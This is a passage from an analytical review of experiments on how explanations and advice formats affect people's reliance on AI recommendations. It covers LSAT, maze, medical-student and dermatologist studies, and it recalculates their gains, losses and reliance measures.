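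The book reviews did not fit this pattern. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 5% higher with Explain-Top-1 than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who saw them in the feedback and learned to rely on the AI less. In a survey afterwards, 30% of the coded answers from the book task described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. People in real jobs rarely get such prompt feedback, so this effect may be weaker outside an experiment.

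The split also depends on very few cases, because the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions. Having a hundred participants answer the same eight reviews cannot show how people would respond to other errors. The finding is more credible because an earlier pilot on beer reviews, using a simpler AI, produced the same pattern.

Explanations added so little partly because the confidence score was already useful. In both sets of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 items where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. A person who followed the AI on the 25 most confident beer reviews and answered the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy that unaided people had on beer reviews overall, would get 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89% (own calculation). Participants who saw only the confidence score also got 89%. The person's real accuracy would probably be lower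 than this estimate, because reviews where the AI is less confident may also be harder for people.

The Adaptive explanations did make people agree less with the AI when it was unsure. But 18 of those 25 uncertain recommendations were correct, so distrusting them would lose more right answers than it gained unless people could tell which seven were wrong.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results that show a similar cancellation. Participants seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when the AI also gave predicted outcomes, but accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, which the paper attributes to "two compensating effects".

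### Following too often, or following on the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues' split suggests that people relied on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses their LSAT data to measure how much of the lost accuracy came from this. It compares participants with two imaginary decision-makers. The first uses all the available information to choose, case by case, between the AI's answer and a person's. The second has the same information, but when the two answers differ, it must accept the AI's as often as the participants did. The gap between the two is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between the second and the participants is the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

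Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Just telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped them little. The size of the loss from following the AI on the wrong questions is less certain, because the main calculation uses the same data to train and score the ideal decision-maker, which makes perfect choices look more achievable than they are. A cruder calculation that avoids this problem led to the same conclusions.

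Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, looked for the effect in more data, including both of Bansal and colleagues' review tasks. They estimated discrimination and the general readiness to follow advice for each of 16 conditions in which people saw explanations or extra information about the AI, with 50,390 decisions in total. Explanations produced no clear overall pattern in either measure. This counts against both the hope that explanations generally improve discrimination and the idea that they always make people more compliant.

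Their figures for advice without explanations indicate how a purely persuasive explanation might affect decisions. Across ten datasets, the AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of cases, and they adopted its answer in only 34% of these. It wrongly contradicted them in 13% of cases, and they kept their own correct answer in 80% of these. An explanation that persuaded people to accept the AI's answer in every disagreement would thus correct about 14% of all decisions and make about 10% wrong (own calculation). Average accuracy would rise by three or four points, even though people would no longer reject any wrong answer that contradicted their own.

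### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations may fail to reduce overreliance on AI because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. A written argument about an LSAT question takes about as long to assess as the question takes to answer, so many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. If an explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone, people should check more and overreliance should fall.

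They tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to people's 83.5% accuracy in pilot studies. In the explanation condition, the screen also highlighted the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

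The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the hard mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no detectable difference on the easy (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones. On the statistical model's scale, which is not in percentage points, the reduction was 1.74 for hard mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 for medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08), so a moderate benefit on medium mazes remains possible. In an exploratory analysis, average accuracy on the hard mazes also rose.

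Other studies in the series varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer while keeping the task the same. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from overreliance with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants in that condition followed a wrong suggestion. Overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

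The blue path shows how far the argument extends, but it has little practical value because software that can detect a path crossing a wall could reject that path without asking a person. Even the ordinary highlighted path is an unusually good explanation, because a wrong answer always has a visible flaw. In the LSAT task, by contrast, a researcher wrote the arguments for wrong answers to match the others.

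Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, focused on this difference in a 2023 paper, *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. A person can use a path through a maze to check whether an exit is right, but highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive on balance. Fok and Weld think most decision tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so they expect complementary performance to be rare. The survey answers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fit this view. Only 5% of the answers the researchers coded mentioned using explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and for the LSAT only 2% did.

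When the AI is wrong, both accounts predict fewer errors if the explanation makes the mistake easy to spot. If it does not, Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument implies that better pay or higher stakes could still help, because people would put more effort into the task. On Fok and Weld's view, studying the explanation more closely would achieve little if it contains nothing to verify, although people could still solve the problem themselves.

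Neither account fully explains why explanations made people do worse when the AI was wrong in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. An explanation that doesn't help people check the AI's answer should leave overreliance unchanged, as the written maze directions did. Perhaps a fluent argument for a wrong answer persuades people in a way that a list of turns does not. The maze experiments cannot test this because they did not include persuasive arguments.

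### Job applicants, prices and other recent tests

An experiment published in February 2026 found that explanations did harm mainly when the AI was wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants' suitability from their CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores. The researchers measured how far each rating departed from the algorithm's score, which captures partial adjustments that a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss.

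Participants departed further from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones, so they noticed some of the errors. Explanations had little effect when the score was accurate, but when it was wrong, people who saw an explanation stayed closer to the score. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought an explanation that clashed with the CV would make the mistake easier to notice.

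A pooled average would make this harm look about half as large (own calculation), because the cases with accurate scores would dilute it. Unlike in the earlier examples, those cases showed little or no gain to cancel the loss. All the errors in the experiment underrated the applicant, so the result may not extend to inflated scores. Participants rated the applicants in August and September 2022, so it may also not extend to people now used to AI advice.

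In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found signs of competing effects within the cases where the AI was wrong. In their experiment, 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help, and some saw which features had influenced its recommendation. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation, and how often they replaced a wrong first judgement with a correct one.

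People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and saw it as more responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with giving up correct judgements more often. Apart from these links, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a correct judgement. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people accepted a useful correction. If these opposing influences are real, an evaluation could show little change on the AI's errors even when it analyses them separately from the correct outputs. The evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because the researchers assigned explanations to participants but only measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility. Other differences between people could therefore account for part of the links.

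Sometimes average accuracy stays flat and no opposite effects are visible. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit further crimes. Adding analyses written by a large language model did not significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that AI help raised accuracy on abstract visual puzzles from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heatmaps or predicted probabilities to the bare prediction did not significantly improve accuracy. In every condition with AI help, participants agreed with correct predictions far more often than they reached the right answer despite a wrong one.

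## Medical students given explained AI advice

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's so that persuasion alone could not raise average accuracy. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (preprint, December 2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues used an AI that was more accurate than its users, and average accuracy did rise. Explanations improved medical students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3 points. Given that gain, a hospital might reasonably ask why it should care about the loss when the AI is wrong.

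### Fifteen cases and four kinds of advice

The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each worked through 15 cases with five possible answers, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Khanna and colleagues drew the cases from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education and examinations. They describe the cases as prescription scenarios but call the answers diagnoses. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, which answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly. The students scored 61.7% in a test before the main task.

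For each case, a student first divided 100% among the five answers according to how likely each seemed. The student then predicted how certain they would be after the advice, read it, and divided the 100% again. For each set of probabilities, the researchers paid 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared gaps between those probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others). Under this rule, a student who is 70% sure of an answer can expect to earn the most by stating 70%.

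Students drew cards that assigned them to one of four groups of 64 or 65, all of which received AI advice. Two groups saw a single recommendation, and two saw probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. One group in each pair also saw a short explanation.

Accuracy in this experiment means the probability students assigned to the correct answer, not the share of decisions they got right. Some of the 6.3-point gain could therefore come from students becoming more confident in correct answers they would have chosen anyway.

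### Gains on eleven cases and losses on four

| Average probability on the correct answer | AI-correct cases | AI-incorrect cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice with an explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

Weighting the two effects by the AI's accuracy and error rate gives the reported average:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = +3.3 points

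The loss is less certain than the gain. In a regression that allows for differences between students, the gain was 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.5) and the loss was 4.4 points (0.3 to 8.6). Students made 2,827 decisions with correct advice and 1,028 with incorrect advice, or exactly 11 and four per student (own calculation). If all students saw the same 15 cases, as the description suggests, the estimated loss depends on only four mistakes by GPT-4o, even fewer than in Bansal and colleagues' tasks.

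The advice itself changed students' answers far more than the explanations did. Before seeing any advice, students put roughly 55% on the correct answer in the cases the AI got right and 30% in those it got wrong (estimated here from the published averages for students whose first answer was right or wrong). Advice without an explanation thus added about 32 points when it was right and subtracted about 15 when it was wrong. Withholding the explanations would undo only a small part of the harm from wrong advice.

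The losses from explanations fell mainly on students who had started with the right answer. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, they ended up with 35.7% on the correct answer without an explanation and 21.3% with one. The gains went mainly to students who had started with a wrong answer and received correct advice. Explanations raised their figure from 74.6% to 88.4%.

### How one explanation can help and harm

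Khanna and colleagues propose that a language model's explanations are equally persuasive whether its answer is right or wrong. Their model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a student puts 30% on an answer and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four answers, the student should move to:

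0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) ≈ 82%

In the model, an explanation multiplies the weight on the recommended answer by exp(λ*q), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly the student responds to that. If this factor is 2, the student puts 90% on the recommended answer instead of 82%, which helps if the recommendation is right. If it is wrong and the student had initially put 40% on the correct answer, Bayes' rule alone would cut that to about 10%, and adding the explanation would cut it to under 6% (own calculations). The explanation has both effects because any extra probability on the AI's answer must come from the other answers.

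To test this, the researchers used each student's probabilities to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change. They counted a student as overreliant if this implied accuracy exceeded 73%, the AI's true accuracy, so a student could rely too much even on correct advice. With explanations, the implied accuracy was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. The abstract highlights the first figure as 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. But without explanations, the figures were already 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations added only about four and three points.

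These results show that explanations made students follow the AI more. They are weaker evidence for Khanna and colleagues' other claim, that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap in implied accuracy between correct and incorrect advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 points with them (own calculation), so by this measure students' ability to tell the two apart hardly changed.

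The evidence for worse discrimination comes from a different measure, the distance between a student's first and second sets of probabilities. Explanations increased this distance by 0.084 when the AI was wrong and by 0.030 when it was right, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. But wrong advice contradicts a student's first answer more often than correct advice does, which leaves more room for a large change. A fairer test would compare students whose first answers disagreed with the AI to the same degree.

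Explanations also made students more certain, by 0.032 when the AI was right and 0.046 when it was wrong. Certainty is measured as the sum of the squared probabilities, which runs from 0.2 for an even split to 1 for complete confidence in one answer. This increase fits the proposed mechanism, but anything that pushed students towards the AI's answer could have had the same effect. Equal persuasiveness remains an assumption of the model because the experiment includes no ratings of the explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on chest X-rays, found that even correct explanations led people to agree with the AI's advice when they were attached to wrong advice.

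### Advice given as probabilities

Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6.0 and 6.6 points respectively, so the net gains were 2.6 and 4.0 points. The researchers had expected probabilities to reduce the harm from explanations, since telling people how uncertain an AI is should help them discount its mistakes. They suggest that probabilities increased the harm because an explanation makes a vague signal convincing.

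On cases the AI got wrong, explanations hurt students who saw probabilities more than those who saw a single recommendation, but the students who saw probabilities still did better. Without an explanation, they put 18.2% on the correct answer, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. With an explanation, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. The larger drop therefore does not show that giving students probabilities is a bad idea.

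Chance could also explain why one loss was larger than the other. The difference is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 (own calculation from the two reported standard errors). The two formats also conveyed slightly different information, although the theory assumes it was the same. The probabilities could include a second possible answer, which may have been useful when the first was wrong.

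### An earlier draft with different figures

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives different headline effects of +4.3 points when the AI is right, −4.6 when it is wrong, and +3.2 overall. These figures are inconsistent, because weighting the first two by the AI's accuracy of 73.4% gives about +1.9 overall (own calculation). The +3.2 instead matches the regression effects of +6.0 and −4.4, which both versions report. Both versions also have the same main results table, with effects of +6.3, −4.9 and +3.3.

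The undated version is almost certainly the earlier one, because it has section headings marked "OLD", placeholders for table numbers, and three overlapping accounts of one analysis. The December preprint also corrects the net effect for one group of students from +1.0 to −0.72 in its table, though its conclusion still gives the old figure. Khanna and colleagues do not explain in either version where +4.3 and −4.6 came from. Since the underlying table did not change, the December figures are the ones to use.

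The draft's main hypothesis was that the harm would be larger than the benefit. In the experiment, the benefit was larger, and the hypothesis in the December version is only that the two effects will have opposite signs.

### Whether the average is enough

A hospital cannot show explanations only when the AI is right, because if it knew which outputs were wrong, it would correct them. It has to accept the gains and losses together, as doctors do when they prescribe a useful drug that has side effects. If the AI's accuracy and the harm from mistakes are the same in the hospital as in the test, and doctors behave as the students did, the hospital should decide based on the net effect. Rejecting explanations because of the 4.9-point loss would then protect some patients but harm a larger number.

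But this argument would also justify removing the student. Students with explained advice put about 71% on the correct answer across all cases, while copying the AI every time would have given 73.4% (own calculation). Always copying would have raised the average by 5.4 points over advice alone, more than the explanations did, even though students would have caught none of the AI's mistakes. The explanations therefore moved students closer to copying the AI, which raised the average. A hospital that still wants a doctor to check the AI's advice must value something this average leaves out, or expect the AI's mistakes to be more frequent or more harmful in practice.

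The separate effects make it possible to calculate how much more frequent or costly they would have to be. Let *g* be the gain on AI-correct cases, *l* the size of the loss on AI-incorrect ones, *a* the AI's accuracy and *w* the cost of a point lost relative to the value of a point gained. Explanations break even when:

*a* × *g* = *w* × (1 − *a*) × *l*

If losses and gains matter equally (*w* = 1), explanations would do net harm if the AI's accuracy were below the break-even value of *l*/(*g* + *l*) = 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. With accuracy fixed at 73.4%, they would do so if losses mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as gains, the break-even weight given by (0.734 × 6.3)/(0.266 × 4.9). The table repeats these calculations for the other estimates (own calculations).

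| Estimate | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy | Break-even weight on losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% | 3.5 |
| Regression | 6.0 | 4.4 | 42% | 3.8 |
| Single recommendation | 6.6 | 3.1 | 32% | 5.9 |
| Probabilities | 6.0 | 6.6 | 52% | 2.5 |

Few hospitals would adopt an AI inaccurate enough to cross the accuracy threshold, because it would be wrong on more than half its cases. The threshold for how heavily losses count is easier to cross. Losses could plausibly count 3.5 times as much as gains if the AI tends to fail on patients for whom the wrong drug is dangerous, while its correct advice mostly concerns choices between similar treatments. The opposite is also possible, and the experiment cannot show which is true because it scored every case alike. The weight at which explanations do net harm also depends on the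 AI's accuracy. If accuracy fell to 60% on a hospital's own patients, explanations would do net harm once losses counted more than about 1.9 times as much as gains. At 90%, the figure would be about 11.6 (own calculations).

Another objection is that the explanations did the most harm when the student was right and the AI was wrong, which is when a human check is most useful. In these cases, they lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. Such cases made up only about 8% of all decisions (own estimate), so they have little influence on the average. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should judge explanations partly by how often doctors still catch them. The counterargument is that wrong advice overturned most of these students' correct judgements even without explanations, so the safeguard was already weak.

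These break-even points all assume that people's behaviour stays the same as the AI's accuracy or the stakes change, which is unlikely. Students were told in the instructions that the AI was more than 70% accurate. People who knew an AI was right less than half the time would probably follow it less, with or without explanations, which could reduce both the gain and the loss. With a better AI, people might check less and miss more of its mistakes. Higher stakes might make them check more, as better pay did in the maze experiments. The figures of 44% and 3.5 are therefore useful for judging how robust the average is, but they aren't predictions of what would happen at those points.

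Other experiments suggest that the effects do vary between groups. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. If correct explanations really have no benefit, AI explanations would lower average accuracy unless they were always correct.

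Khanna and colleagues expect practising doctors, who have less time, to rely on explained advice even more than students do. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in an experiment with laypeople and experienced primary care physicians. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. If the laypeople's figures are percentage points, explanations break even for them when the AI is right about 62% of the time (own calculation), compared with 44% for the Wuhan students.

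Experience did not always protect the physicians. Xu and colleagues also found that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first. The Wuhan students always recorded their own view before seeing the advice, so the harm could be larger where doctors see the AI's answer first.

### Selective explanations and their price

Khanna and colleagues conclude that regulators should allow AI systems to explain their advice selectively. They estimate gains of 4.4 points from explaining advice only when the AI is confident and 4.7 points from explaining it only to less competent doctors, compared with 3.3 points from explaining everything to everybody.

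The comparison appears to be mistaken. The 4.4-point gain applies only to the 52% of cases where the AI is confident enough, and the 4.7-point gain only to the less competent half of the students. Decisions made without explanations don't improve, so either policy yields an average gain of about 2.3 points across all decisions (own calculation), less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything. Withholding explanations helps only where their net effect is negative.

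The preprint identifies one such group, students with above-average competence and below-average confidence. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong, a net loss of 0.72 points. The analysis was exploratory, and a regression showed no statistically significant difference in harm between more and less competent students. The result is a reason to test selective explanations on doctors, but it is not enough evidence to base a rule on.

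The abstract puts the value of selective explanations at $2.59 billion a year and that of universal ones at $1.82 billion. These estimates assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error. Multiplying those inputs by 3.3% gives about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure for universal explanations (own calculation). The method also assumes that each percentage point of probability a doctor adds to the correct answer lowers the rate of diagnostic errors by one percentage point, but a doctor who becomes surer of the right answer may prescribe the same drug as before.

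## Dermatologists who answered before and after AI advice

The medical students in Wuhan gave their own answer for each case, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether a student whose final answer matches the AI's followed the advice or already agreed with it.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. Average accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9% after the advice. It rose by 3.1 percentage points on cases where the AI was correct and fell by 7.1 points on cases where it was incorrect. The article reports the number of cases for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so its results can also be used to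 compare the many ways researchers measure reliance.

### Twenty-four lesions and a simulated AI

Most of the dermatologists joined after an email to members of their professional association in Germany, and they had 15.5 years of experience on average. Between June and September 2023, each rated images of 24 lesions online by moving a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"). The screen then showed the AI's rating next to theirs, and they could move the slider again.

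Küper and colleagues made up the AI's ratings instead of using a real system. Whatever the dermatologists answered, 19 ratings pointed toward the correct answer and five toward the wrong one. Participants were told that the AI was 80% accurate. The researchers counted a dermatologist's answer as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or 40 or below for a benign one, so answers from 41 to 60 were always wrong.

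| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

On the 4,237 decisions with correct AI advice, the dermatologists' correct answers rose from 2,853 before the advice to 2,986 after it, a gain of 3.1 percentage points. On the 1,115 decisions with incorrect advice, they fell from 569 to 490, a loss of 7.1 points. Weighted by their shares of all decisions (19/24 and 5/24), the two changes give a net gain of 1.0 point (own calculations).

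The article's rounding obscures this. Its text gives the two overall accuracies as 63% and 65%, which looks like a gain of two points. The average dermatologist gained 0.60 of a correct answer on images with correct advice and lost 0.35 on images with incorrect advice, but the text describes these changes as 1/24 and 2/24, as if each dermatologist had gained one correct answer and lost two. The article also prints the effect size for the overall gain as 4.5, which appears to be the standard deviation of the change in percentage points. Dividing the gain by this figure gives an effect size of about 0.22, which is small (own calculations).

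The design makes it fairly clear that the advice caused the changes. Only nine of the 5,352 answers changed between right and wrong in a direction that the advice cannot explain. Six went from right to wrong after correct advice, and three went from wrong to right after incorrect advice. By contrast, the mammogram readers read the same films in two separate sessions and changed about 14% of their decisions on cancers, partly for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

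The size of the loss is less certain because it depends on few images. Küper and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random, yet the dermatologists' first answers were right on 67.3% of the cases the AI got right and only 51.0% of those it got wrong. This gap should have largely disappeared if each dermatologist had received a different random set of errors. They probably all saw the same five errors, and those images happened to be harder. Five other images could have produced a larger or smaller loss.

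### What each measure counts

Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's, whether or not they are right. It includes answers that people would have given without the AI's advice.

The switching rate removes the first problem because it is the share of cases in which a person adopted the AI's answer, counting only those where their first answer differed from it. In 1,953 cases, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both. The dermatologists switched in 221 of these cases, or 11.3% (own calculation), which is about one switch per dermatologist. The switching rate still doesn't distinguish switches to a correct answer from switches to a wrong one.

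A person can also move towards the AI without adopting its answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who moves from 30 to 40 when the AI's rating is 80 has moved a fifth of the way to that rating, so the weight is 0.2. The average weight in this experiment was about 0.1. The weight doesn't show whether the advice was right, and it becomes unstable when the first answer is already close to the advice. With the same AI rating, moving from 78 to 80 gives a weight of 1, the same as moving from 10 to 80.

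Overreliance and underreliance rates take correctness into account, but researchers calculate them in different ways. The simplest overreliance rate counts every wrong final answer on cases where the AI was wrong. For the dermatologists, that is 625 of 1,115 answers (56.1%), including 543 that were already wrong before the advice. Another rate includes only the 569 answers that were right before the advice, of which 82 became wrong (14.4%). A formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the same 82 by all 1,953 disagreements, which gives 4.2% (own calculations). Readers comparing overreliance between studies therefore need to check what each study divided by.

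Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that use only the disagreements and keep correct and incorrect advice apart:

- relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI's advice was right;
- relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept when the AI's advice was wrong.

When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%), a rate called relative AI reliance. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%), a rate called relative self-reliance.

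The table shows the measures for the dermatologists and for the 100 invented cases from the start of this report. For the invented cases, the unaided answers count as first answers, and the calculation assumes that nobody abandons an answer that matches the AI's. The middle column shows what the result would have been if everybody had ignored the AI (own calculations).

| Measure | 100 cases, aided | 100 cases, AI ignored | Dermatologists |
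| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 72% | 72% | 64.9% |
| Agreement with the AI | 84% | 68% | at most 67.5% |
| Switching rate | 16/32 (50%) | 0/32 (0%) | 11.3% |
| Wrong answers on AI-incorrect cases | 80% | 40% | 56.1% |
| Wrong answers on AI-correct cases | 15% | 25% | 29.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 8/20 (40%) | 0/20 (0%) | 10.0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/12 (33%) | 12/12 (100%) | 85.6% |
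| Accuracy when first answer and AI disagreed | 12/32 (37.5%) | 12/32 (37.5%) | 32.1% |

(Agreement is an upper limit for the dermatologists because some wrong answers fell in the undecided middle of the scale.)

Five of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report the measure in the last row, which is accuracy in cases of disagreement. In the invented example, it is no more informative than average accuracy, because it still combines the eight errors that people corrected with the eight right answers that they gave up. Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures separates the corrected errors from the lost right answers.

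The pair does not show how often each kind of disagreement arises, though, and the net effect depends on that. Let *D*₁ be the share of all decisions where the AI is right and the first answer wrong, and *D*₂ the share where the first answer is right and the AI wrong. If people change their answers only when they disagree with the AI, then:

**net effect = *D*₁ × relative AI reliance − *D*₂ × (1 − relative self-reliance)**

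For the dermatologists, this gives 25.9 × 0.100 − 10.6 × 0.144, or about +1.1 points. The nine unexplained changes account for the small difference from the actual gain. Dermatologists were more likely to switch when the AI wrongly contradicted them (14.4%) than when it correctly did so (10.0%), but accuracy rose because correct contradictions were 2.4 times as common (own calculations).

### More weight on correct advice, but more switches to wrong answers

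Küper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, because the weight of advice was slightly but significantly higher when the AI was right. The switching counts suggest the opposite, possibly because of the scoring rule.

Suppose the AI rates a lesion at 80 and a dermatologist's first answer is 30. If the lesion is benign, that answer is right, but it stops being right once it reaches 41, 22% of the way to the AI's rating. If the lesion is malignant, the first answer is wrong, and the dermatologist has to move 62% of the way, to 61, to correct it (own calculation). The same modest shift can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one but leave a wrong answer uncorrected. Some of the 82 lost answers may come from dermatologists who only became unsure, which is a milder effect than accepting the AI's mistake.

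Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI corrected more of their errors after right advice, but kept fewer of their right answers after wrong advice. According to the article, trust explained up to 24.1% of the variation in these measures. Its test statistics imply about 6%, and 0.241 appears to be the correlation before squaring (own calculation). More experienced dermatologists corrected fewer of their errors after right advice, but kept more of their right answers after wrong advice. Yet accuracy rose by 0.7 points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, with no significant difference between the groups. Comparing only these gains would hide the link between experience and how dermatologists used the advice.

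### Amount and quality of reliance

Trust seems to have changed how much the dermatologists relied on the AI without making them better at choosing when to do so. In 2023, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, set out the mathematics of this distinction between the amount and the quality of reliance. They consider tasks with two possible answers, an AI of accuracy *a* and a person who accepts a share *A* of its recommendations. If the person can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy is:

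expected accuracy = *A* × *a* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *a*)

The first term covers right recommendations that the person accepts, and the second covers wrong ones that they reject. As with blind following, accepting more recommendations raises this figure even if the person's judgement doesn't improve, as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

In the invented example, agreement with the AI rises from 68% to 84%. Accepting recommendations at random would give an accuracy of 60.8% at the first rate and 70.4% at the second. Actual accuracy is 72% in both cases, so people's advantage over random acceptance shrinks from 11.2 percentage points to 1.6 (own calculations), which means they rely on the AI more but are worse at choosing which recommendations to accept.

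The same accuracy can also come from very different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 70% of the time, people can reach a final accuracy of 70% while accepting anywhere from 40% to 100% of its recommendations. At 40%, they would have to accept only correct recommendations, while at 100% they would not need to judge anything.

Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, provides a single number for quality. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to a person. Correct advice seems more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The person accepts any advice whose plausibility is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations,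 measures discrimination:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of incorrect advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If only the threshold changes, d′ stays the same.

In the invented example, people's answers match 75% of the AI's correct outputs and 40% of its incorrect ones before they see its advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.93. Afterwards, the shares are 85% and 80%, and d′ is about 0.19. Because people had not yet seen any advice, the 0.93 describes how well their own answers separated the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. If d′ had stayed at 0.93 while the threshold fell until people accepted 85% of correct outputs, they would have accepted only about 54% of incorrect ones. Average accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 77% (own calculations).

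Berger and colleagues used signal detection to explain why people gained so little from advice across ten datasets. Compared with no help, AI advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong (own calculation from their estimates). They conclude that people are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and follow advice too rarely.

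Berger and colleagues propose collecting independent answers instead of giving people AI advice. One person and the AI each judge a case, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In a simulation using the unaided answers in the datasets, this method was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people advice, although it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

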